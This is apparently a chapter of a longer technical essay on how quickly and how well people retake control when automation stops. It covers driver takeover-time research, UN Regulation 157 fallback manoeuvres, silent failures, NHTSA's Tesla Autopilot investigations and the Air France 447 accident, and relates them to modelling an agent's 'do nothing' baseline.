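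The drivers' takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The newspaper readers were slower than the people who monitored, and their times varied more. A later paper, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reported that having no time pressure delayed drivers by a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what they had been doing.

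The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advised designers to look at the range of takeover times as well as the average. But the experiment measured how long people take when they are free to choose, and a person who took 25 seconds to put down a newspaper on an empty road might have done it in three with a wreck ahead.

### What 129 studies found

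*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of this work, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most studies tested several conditions, such as with and without a tablet, so the synthesis includes 520 average takeover times. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds.

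Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study that differed in only one respect, which allows causal conclusions. Second, they correlated takeover time with features of the experiment across all 520 averages, which uses far more data but doesn't separate the effects of different features. Third, they fitted a statistical model to the same data that estimated each feature's effect while holding the others fixed and allowing for differences between studies. The model predicted a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its reference case, an urgent Level 3 takeover with a sound alert and a visual side task on a mounted screen.

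| Factor | Change within studies | Averages across studies | Model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | 3.95 s at low urgency, 2.25 s at high | 3.43 s at low urgency, 2.15 s at high |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 3.61 s with, 2.54 s without | 2.71 s with, 2.15 s without |
| Visual side task | +0.29 s (hands free) | 2.89 s with, 2.49 s without | 2.15 s with, 1.95 s without |
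| Sound alert | −1.41 s (against a visual alert alone) | 2.80 s with, 2.33 s without | 2.15 s with, 2.66 s without |
| Second takeover | −1.00 s | not coded | not included |

The row on sound alerts shows why it is useful to use more than one method. Drivers who heard an alert took over more slowly than drivers who did not in the comparison across studies, but faster in the within-study comparison and the model. The likely reason is that experimenters tend to use alerts in Level 3 scenarios, where drivers also have more time and more distractions. The within-study figure comes from five or fewer studies, but the model's estimate is in the same direction. Vibration in the seat or wheel also shortened takeover times.

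Drivers took over more slowly when using handheld devices than when doing visual tasks in general. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having to put the device down and move the arms, which can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. Drivers' age had no consistent effect, although several experiments compared people in their twenties with people around seventy.

A later review of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, summarised by the Athens road safety group NRSO, also found that alerts shorten takeover times. But it estimated that each additional second of time budget lengthens takeover time by only 1.8 per cent, and that denser traffic shortens it. Zhang and colleagues found that the budget had a larger effect, and that drivers took over more slowly when they had to consider other road users. Dense traffic might keep drivers alert but also give them more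 to check, so its net effect could easily depend on which experiments a review includes.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the most recent review, covers 100 articles but does not pool their results into new averages. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that many people need longer. Individual studies recommend allowing 5 to 15 seconds. However, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm if they see no reason for it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the studies where they could calculate it, the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time.

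### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget with a distinction from research on ordinary braking. Heikki Summala argued that a driver's ability to react quickly differs from her motivation to do so, since she does not always need to react as fast as she can. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before taking the wheel. The distinction might also explain the weak effect of age. Older people react more slowly in laboratory tests, but they may compensate by taking over sooner than they have to.

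Forecasts can therefore be wrong when they apply takeover times from one situation to another. Using times from relaxed handovers would make drivers seem too slow to respond in an emergency, while times from emergencies underestimate how long drivers take for a planned exit.

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, looked for models that could predict such differences. They found that drivers respond to a takeover much as they respond to an emergency in manual driving, only with a delay. The models they considered most promising assume that people accumulate evidence. Signs of danger add up in the driver's mind, along with some random noise, and she acts when the total reaches a threshold. Her reaction time therefore varies, and is shorter when the signs are stronger.

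One such sign is looming, the rate at which an obstacle grows in the driver's view. For a car approaching a wreck at constant speed, looming is roughly 1 divided by the time left to the collision. If the budget is B seconds, the time left after t seconds is B − t. Leaving out the noise, and writing k for the weight the driver gives to looming, the evidence at time t is

E(t) = k · ln( B / (B − t) )

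If she acts when E reaches a threshold a, her takeover time is

T = B · (1 − e^(−a/k))

In this simplified version, takeover time is a fixed fraction of the budget, which is surprisingly close to some of the data. Drivers in the study by Gold and colleagues braked after 41 per cent of a 5-second budget and 44 per cent of a 7-second one. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed earlier studies and found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, or between 38 and 51 per cent of the budget. But the simplified version doesn't fit well with the 1.8 per cent per second in the Athens review. It also ignores that a driver staring at a tablet sees no looming until she looks up, and it can't apply to the newspaper readers, for whom motivation is the better explanation because they had nothing in front of them to loom.

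In an inaction rollout, a model of this kind could supply the factor P(h | s) for the driver's next action. The state s would have to include how much evidence the driver has gathered so far, because two drivers looking at the same wreck may be at different distances from their thresholds.

### Slow drivers behind a fast average

Even with an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, whether a 5-second budget is long enough depends on the slowest drivers. Takeover times are typically skewed to the right, as in a lognormal distribution, with many drivers near the average and a long tail of slower ones.

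Suppose that takeover times are lognormal with a mean m of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation s of 1.4 seconds. The logarithm of the takeover time then follows a normal distribution with

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1 + 1.4²/2.7²) ≈ 0.238

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 = ln(2.7) − 0.119 ≈ 0.874

The share of drivers who need more than 5 seconds is

P(T > 5) = 1 − Φ( (ln 5 − 0.874) / 0.488 ) = 1 − Φ(1.51) ≈ 6.6%

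where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The median driver takes over after 2.4 seconds, yet about one in fifteen is too late.

The standard deviation of 1.4 seconds is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues report a similar figure, 1.45 seconds, but it measures the spread among 520 averages, not among individual drivers. With a standard deviation of 1 second, 2.9 per cent of drivers would be late, and with 2 seconds, 10.3 per cent would be. Small experiments are a poor guide to the right value. In the study by Gold and colleagues, the braking times of drivers who had 5 seconds had a standard deviation of 0.34 seconds. A lognormal curve fitted to their results would put only one driver in 50 million beyond the budget, but a group of fifteen people is too small to support that estimate.

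Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together across experiments, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to increase the variation between drivers. The average in conditions with a handheld device was about 3.6 seconds. If the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, the share of drivers who miss a 5-second budget rises from 6.6 to 18 per cent, although the mean has risen by only a third. The mean therefore gives a designer some information about the tail, but Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this too far, because crashes may come from very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Their averages also leave out participants who never reacted, and a lognormal distribution cannot represent these people because everyone in it eventually takes over.

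Many experiments measure the time budget up to the moment of collision, which also makes drivers look better than they are. At 120 km/h, a wreck 5 seconds away is 167 metres ahead. A car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs 69 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 2.9 seconds of the request to stop in time. In the illustrative distribution, 34 per cent of drivers would be later than that, though some of them could still steer around the wreck or hit it at a lower speed.

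### First response and regained control

A driver who has touched the brake may not yet understand what is going on. In another experiment, published by Gold and Klaus Bengler in 2014, drivers given 5 seconds of warning first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. With 7 seconds of warning, they took 0.9 and 1.8 seconds, so the longer warning barely changed these early steps. Drivers spent most of the additional time between taking hold of the wheel and using it, while they worked out what to do.

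The driver's first action seldom completes the takeover. McDonald and colleagues describe what follows as a loop in which the driver acts, looks at the result and corrects. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* observes that researchers have no clear definition of when a takeover begins or ends. Depending on the study, it might end when the driver puts a hand on the wheel, when she presses the pedal or when the car is running steadily again.

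In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported a simulator study in which drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. When the system had switched off because they were looking away from the road, their gaze also kept wandering for some time afterwards. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing further to avoid the collision.

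Takeover time can mislead as a measure of safety. In the Athens review, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more weaving in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Emergencies produce both fast reactions and collisions, so the fast reactions probably don't cause most of those crashes. But a rollout that treats the driver as competent as soon as she touches the brake will be most wrong when she reacts fastest.

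### From the simulator to the road

Participants in simulator studies are in no physical danger, and they know the researchers have planned an event during the drive. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, list this knowledge of a planned event among the limits of the evidence. Feeling safe may slow drivers' responses because they have less reason to hurry, while expecting an event may speed them up because they are ready for it. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers reacted about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster if they could anticipate the request. Most of the studies they collected tested the same people more than once.

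The quality of the simulator may matter less. It had no significant effect in Zhang and colleagues' model. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in low-fidelity simulators, but those experiments were also simpler and gave drivers no side task, so the simulators may not be the cause. Only eight of the 36 papers it reviewed reported a crash rate.

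Takeover times recorded on real roads give no evidence that simulators make drivers look too fast, because they are shorter than those in the experiments. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. From those records they calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the experimental figure. However, manufacturers' records usually come from trained test drivers who are paid to watch the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly somebody reading a newspaper would take over.

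*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers using Level 2 systems. It examined 6,206 of these in detail, after removing cases where the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. When drivers braked or steered, they had started to do so before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of cases. Simulator studies time the driver's response from the takeover request, but on the road with a Level 2 system, the driver often acts first and the system then disengages.

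Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases where the car was closing in on the one in front when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after they had control. This supports the simulator finding that danger can continue to grow after the handover. The results also fit the looming account, since the drivers' braking followed a model in which looming is the main signal, and disengagements were more common when the assisted car let looming exceed what that model would allow.

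The dataset can't show how often drivers fail to take over, because it includes only cases in which they did. Its drivers were also supposed to be watching the road. It is strong evidence about how people brake once they decide to act, but weaker evidence about how a distracted Level 3 driver responds to a takeover request.

Real cars can also give less warning than the experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations where their lane-keeping reached its limits. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. In the lognormal example, only about one driver in 700 would respond within 0.56 seconds. To avoid a crash in these cars, drivers would generally have to notice the drift without the alert's help, so a half-second error in the simulator times, in either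 direction, would hardly matter there.

### The car that stops itself

If some drivers will always be late, designers can program the car to do something safe when nobody takes over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who go further, recommending that the car stop itself without first asking the driver to take over in situations where drivers are almost certain not to regain stable control.

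UN Regulation 157 requires such a fallback manoeuvre in automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. The original version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes. WP.29, the UN forum that writes these rules, has since prepared a regulation for automated driving systems in general and planned to vote on it in June 2026.

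Under Regulation 157, a system that reaches its limits has to issue a transition demand (a takeover request) and keep driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, it has to intensify the warning within 4 seconds. Once at least 10 seconds have passed, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until the car stops or the driver takes over. For an event it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it has to make the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

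A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The system must therefore be able to keep the car safe for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after it first requests a takeover. In the lognormal example, only about one driver in 600 would not have taken over after 10 seconds. The true share is probably higher, since drivers take longer when they are given more time, and the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed more than 25 seconds. Under this regulation, the car would already have stopped before such a driver took over. Stopping on a motorway can be dangerous, but it is far better than hitting a wreck at full speed.

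A fallback manoeuvre could also serve as the sensible inaction policy that Turner wanted in place of letting go of the controls. In the motorway example, the stop-now baseline at 9:20 would begin with a transition demand. The car would stay in its lane behind the lorry for at least 10 seconds, and then either the driver would be driving or the car would slow to a halt. The forecast of her response would still matter, but a wrong forecast would no longer turn a routine lane change into a choice between two crashes.

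A rollout that ended after 8 seconds, however, would show only normal driving and would miss both the slow driver and the stop. The designers would also have to accept an unusual no-op, because the system that is supposedly doing nothing has to steer, monitor the traffic and brake for those 19 seconds. A system that has lost its sensors or power may be unable to do any of this.

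## Cars that stop responding without warning

UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least 10 seconds to take over, but only if the system detects that a takeover is needed. A system that fails to detect an obstacle does not request one. It keeps steering at the same speed but does nothing about the obstacle, and the driver sees no sign of trouble until the car should have braked.

On a Swedish test track, some drivers watched the danger approach and left the car to handle it. A model of how drivers respond when automation stops without warning therefore can't just take their response to an announced stop and add the time they need to look up. That would assume drivers always act once they see the danger.

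### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 106 Volvo employees, none of them developers of automation, in the driver's seat of a Volvo that drove itself. For half an hour it followed another car around a track at up to 70 km/h, almost without fault. Then the cars approached an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The object was briefly visible across a curve about 14 seconds before the Volvo would have hit it, until the car in front hid it again. With about 3 seconds left, the car in front swerved around it.

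In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car. The car braked for the object by itself, and only one driver steered before it did. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch during the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

To try to fix this, the second experiment had its 16 drivers read a manual that stressed their duty to supervise and intervene, and the car warned them if they looked away for too long. The very long glances disappeared. But this time the car did not brake, and five drivers hit the garbage bag. Fifteen minutes earlier, the car had drifted slowly into the next lane, a hint that it was fallible, and six of the 16 drivers had let it drift.

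For the third experiment, 60 drivers had half an hour of training on the system's limits, usually between a day and two weeks beforehand. The training explained that the car would not detect some obstacles and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half of the drivers also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could keep their hands where they liked. This difference could easily be chance.

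Of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object. The five who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last 5 seconds. In the third, seven of the nine who crashed despite the hands-on reminders had their hands on the wheel shortly before impact.

Watching the road still clearly helped drivers avoid the object. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away during the last 5 seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Only about a third of the drivers who glanced away avoided the object, though that figure rests on nine people. Of those who kept watching the road, about 80 per cent avoided it and 20 per cent crashed.

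### Waiting for the car to brake

Afterwards, most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car. One had been about to steer around the bag but held back, expecting the car to do it. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed in the last two experiments rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't crash. The pilots of Asiana Flight 214 made the same mistake with an autothrottle.

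The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just steered around a garbage bag is unlikely to report complete trust in the car, even if she felt it a minute earlier. Victor and colleagues also acknowledge that some drivers may have looked at the object without registering it. Four of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had not noticed the bag before the car in front swerved, although they had been looking at the road when it first became visible.

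Several features of the test may have made crashes more likely than on a real road. The drivers knew they were in a study, a backup safety driver sat in the car, and some said hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. No comparison group drove the route by hand, so the 28 per cent does not measure how many crashes the automation caused.

Even so, the explanation that drivers were waiting for the car makes sense of how late they acted. A driver who expects the car to brake can learn that it won't only when the moment for braking has passed. Suppose the car normally brakes m seconds before a collision, as the driver knows from experience. At speed v, a car that decelerates at a rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop, a distance it covers in v/2a seconds if nobody brakes. A driver who waits for the car to act first therefore has

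w = m − v/(2a)

seconds to see that it has not braked and to press the pedal herself. In the first experiment, the car braked 2 seconds before impact. At 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) and with hard braking of 8 m/s², w is 2.0 − 1.2, or about 0.8 seconds. If she had decided to brake as soon as the car in front swerved, she would have had 1.8. Steering takes less distance, so this driver might still get around the object, but her wait has used up more than half of the time she had for braking. A car that brakes later and harder leaves her even less.

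Other simulator studies also find a gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a hands-off system made their first evasive manoeuvre significantly later than people driving by hand. The evidence that they also looked at hazards later was much less consistent, and according to the paper, one significant result, for a pedestrian who did not step into the road, may be a false positive.

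The evidence on the value of holding the wheel is mixed. In a simulator study with 91 participants by de Winter and others at Delft University of Technology, people who supervised automation more often failed to respond to hazards, but keeping a hand on the wheel helped. A hand on the wheel shortens the movement once a driver has decided to steer. It helps less when the driver thinks the car is about to steer itself, so the benefit probably depends on what drivers expect of the system.

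### Silent failures in the simulator

The test-track car kept driving and ignored one object. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied something closer to a system that quits altogether. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds while automation drove them along a motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched off without warning twelve times in two short drives. When it did, the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, which was hard to detect, and the dashboard display stopped showing the automation as engaged.

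The drivers regained control after all 360 failures. They took about 1.5 seconds on average when their only other task was reading words from roadside signs, and about 2.2 seconds when they also played a game on a touchscreen. (The paper's text swaps these two averages, but the game clearly slowed people down.) The centre of the car left its lane in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, and 35 of those 50 happened during the game.

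These times are shorter than the 2.72-second average that Zhang and colleagues found across takeover experiments, most of which used a takeover request. This doesn't mean that drivers cope better without one, because the Leeds drivers knew that the system would fail, and it did so every one to three minutes. They took 2.2 seconds to respond to the first failure on a given type of road and 1.6 seconds to respond to the third. The experiment also had no condition with a takeover request, so it didn't measure the effect of a warning. Louw and colleagues expect drivers to detect failures more slowly and less reliably on real roads, although they note that real danger might make drivers more alert.

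Drivers responded faster on curves (1.5 seconds) than on straight roads (2.4 seconds), probably because a car that stops steering in a curve visibly goes the wrong way. Yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on curves. On a straight road, the failure takes longer to notice, but the driver also has more time to correct it. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that response times and steering corrections depended systematically on how severe the steering failure was and how mentally occupied the driver was. Their model, which allows for variation within and between drivers, predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

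In the Leeds study's drive without the game, eye-tracking showed that the share of glances at the area around the status display rose from 19 per cent before a failure to 33 per cent in the first 2 seconds after it, while the share at the road ahead fell from 75 to 64 per cent. The drivers seem to have been checking whether the system was still on when they most needed to watch the road. A takeover request would have made that check unnecessary.

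Across the wider literature, McDonald and colleagues found that silent failures significantly affect both takeover time and how well people control the car afterwards.

### What the Autopilot crashes record

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after crashes at emergency scenes. In 2022, NHTSA described 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the collisions with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of about 8 seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average, too late for the driver to act.

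NHTSA closed the investigation, EA22002, in April 2024. Its analysts had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how early an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes with good enough data. The hazard was visible at least 5 seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and more than 10 seconds before in 19 of those 59. Records showed what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78 per cent, the driver did not steer or steered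 less than a second before the crash.

NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, although they had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement at the time. The vehicle logs fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same whether a driver was reading her messages or watching the lorry and waiting for the car to brake. NHTSA also considered drivers' expectations, and criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control. It found that the system resisted manual steering and switched its steering off when a driver overrode it, whereas rival systems let drivers make a correction and then resumed. If a small correction switches the automated steering off, drivers have a reason not to intervene until they are sure the car is wrong.

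Another 111 crashes happened after only part of the automation stopped. The driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering unintentionally by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car at speed. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. A baseline in which the whole system goes passive would miss this case, because the car would then slow down, giving the driver a clue that the automation had stopped.

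Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to add stronger controls and warnings through a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received it by January 2026. But the agency had opened an inquiry into whether the update works on the same day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that owners have to opt in to part of the remedy and can easily reverse it. The inquiry still appears to be open.

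A separate investigation covers Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* describes crashes in which glare or something in the air impaired the cameras' view and the system gave no alert until just before impact. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported in March that the agency had escalated the investigation, which covers nine crashes and could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

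### Crashes without a denominator

A crash file contains only the takeovers that failed, so the 82 per cent is not the probability that a driver fails to brake in time. Ten late drivers in the file would mean that drivers failed one per cent of the time if Autopilot had failed to respond to 1,000 obstacles, but a third of the time if it had failed to respond to only 30.

The file also doesn't include all the failures. Tesla receives automatic reports mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. A driver who brakes late but hard may hit the obstacle too gently to trigger a report. The severe crashes in the file are therefore more likely to be ones in which nobody braked.

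Wang and Zhou's recordings of ordinary drivers have the opposite gap, since they include only cases where the driver took over. Combining the two would not give a failure rate either, because nobody has counted how often the car needed help. Even defining that count is difficult. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports that drivers frequently switch automation off as a precaution, before it has failed, and in some of those cases the system might have handled the situation. On the test track, the denominator is known because all 76 drivers met the same kind of problem, but the problem was artificial and the drivers worked for the company that built the car.

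### Separate probabilities for seeing and acting

For the driver at 9:20, the inaction rollout needs the probability that she acts in time after a silent stop. It should treat watching the road and acting as separate events:

P(acts) = P(watches) · P(acts | watches) + P(looks away) · P(acts | looks away)

Suppose a camera in the car shows that she has her eyes on the road 95 per cent of the time. A model that assumes watching drivers always act, and distracted ones never do, predicts that she will fail in 5 per cent of silent stops. The third test-track experiment suggests rough values of 0.80 and 0.33 for the two conditional probabilities, which give

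P(acts) ≈ 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.33 ≈ 0.78

She fails in about 22 per cent of cases, more than four times as many as before. The experiment is too small and artificial to justify using these values in a real car. But a better camera would not correct the error, because the missing information is what she expects the car to do.

A takeover request changes that expectation directly, because the driver learns from it that she has to deal with the problem herself. If the baseline assumes that the system alerts the driver when it stops acting, P(acts | watches) should therefore be close to what simulator studies find for takeover requests. If the baseline assumes no alert, the value has to allow for drivers who watch the lorry get closer and wait for the car to brake.

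## Air France 447: the autopilot hands back control

A person who receives a takeover request knows she has to act, but she may not know what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic and sounded an alarm. The pilot flying took the controls almost at once. He was trained, had a colleague beside him, and was flying at 35,000 feet. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

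Search teams raised the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011, and the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, used them to reconstruct the flight. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the sequence of events almost second by second.

### From the alarm to the sea

Shortly after 2:00, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague had 6,547. They were in cloud at night, near tropical storms and close to the aircraft's maximum safe altitude.

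An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked Flight 447's probes at about 2:10:04. The speed readings became unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the system that controls engine power disconnected within seconds. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which the computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", in which they don't. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep.

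A gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying corrected with large side-to-side movements and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. At 2:10:16 his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". He then noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

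At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began calling "stall" and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays were correct again, so the fault that had stopped the autopilot was over. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell.

When the captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall. The recordings stopped at 2:14:28.

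The crew had less time than the 4 minutes and 23 seconds suggest. BEA judged that by about 2:12 UTC, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The crew had no obstacle ahead, unlike the simulator drivers approaching a wreck, and faced a deadline only because of the pilot's own actions.

BEA also simulated the flight up to 2:10:54 with no input from the pilot. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The crew would eventually have had to level the wings, but for those 49 seconds doing nothing would have been better than what the pilot did.

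This matters for an inaction rollout, because the obvious model has a person who either takes over competently or does nothing. It needs a third possibility:

E[loss] = p₁ · L(competent takeover) + p₂ · L(no response) + p₃ · L(harmful response)

Without the last term, the model can never predict anything worse than an aircraft with nobody at the controls.

### An alarm without an explanation

The alarm signalled that the autopilot had stopped, but no message indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. The crew's screen instead listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA thinks this may have made the pilot flying fear that he was going too fast when he was becoming dangerously slow. During the stall, he said he had the impression that they were going fast, cut the power and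 tried to extend the speedbrakes. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning, and this may have made the stall warning harder to notice.

One part of the automation, the flight director, disappeared and reappeared several times. It is a pair of bars on each pilot's display that show where to point the nose. At 2:10:26 it returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about as fast as the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:47 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the bars.

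The stall warning was misleading too. It needed valid angle-of-attack readings, so it stopped when the stall was most extreme and the readings became invalid. About half a minute after the captain returned, the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct response, was making things worse.

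The pilots of Air France 447 could see only cloud and darkness, and some of their instruments were wrong, whereas a motorway driver who hears a takeover request can usually look up and see the hazard. A baseline that assumes an announced stop therefore has to specify what the person is told and what they can find out without the announcement.

### Automation that stops when conditions are hardest

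The ice that stopped the autopilot also made the aircraft harder to fly. It removed the speed readings and the protection against stalling, and the aircraft responded to the pilot's sideways inputs in a way he wasn't used to. The crew had just reduced speed for turbulence. When automatic thrust disconnected, the engines stayed at 84 per cent of their reference fan speed, below the 95 per cent needed for level flight.

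Automated systems often hand back control at bad moments, because designers build them for ordinary conditions and they disengage in unusual ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual.

In an inaction rollout, by contrast, the agent considers doing nothing (a no-op) at every step, and at most steps the weather is fine and nothing is broken. Records of real stops will therefore make people look worse at coping with an arbitrary no-op than they are.

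Suppose that conditions are difficult 1 per cent of the time, and that the automation is 50 times as likely to stop then. Suppose also that crews lose control after 10 per cent of stops in difficult conditions and 0.1 per cent of stops in easy ones. (These numbers are invented.) The share of real stops that happen in difficult conditions is

(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 33.6%

so crews lose control after

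0.336 × 10% + 0.664 × 0.1% ≈ 3.4%

of real stops. For a no-op at a random moment, the figure is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

The forecast has to depend on the conditions at the step in question. A designer who took the rate from accident and incident files would overestimate the danger of doing nothing by a factor of 17. Using 0.2 per cent everywhere would also be wrong, because that is far too low in a storm, where the correct figure is 10 per cent.

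### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise occurs when what a person observes doesn't match what she expects, and it can last until she understands what is happening. The autopilot's disconnection probably caused both. The BEA regards the surprise as normal for any crew, and attributes the pilot's first violent inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice at high altitude.

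Experiments support the idea that surprise makes trained pilots worse at things they know how to do. In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported a study in which 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator. In one test they knew the stall was coming, and in another it took them by surprise. When surprised, they had significantly more trouble following the recovery steps they had been taught.

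An earlier experiment, from 2013, had a similar result with 18 pilots and three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, the pilots responded later to surprising events and carried out the procedures less well. The experimenters took no physiological measurements, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to startle and how much to surprise.

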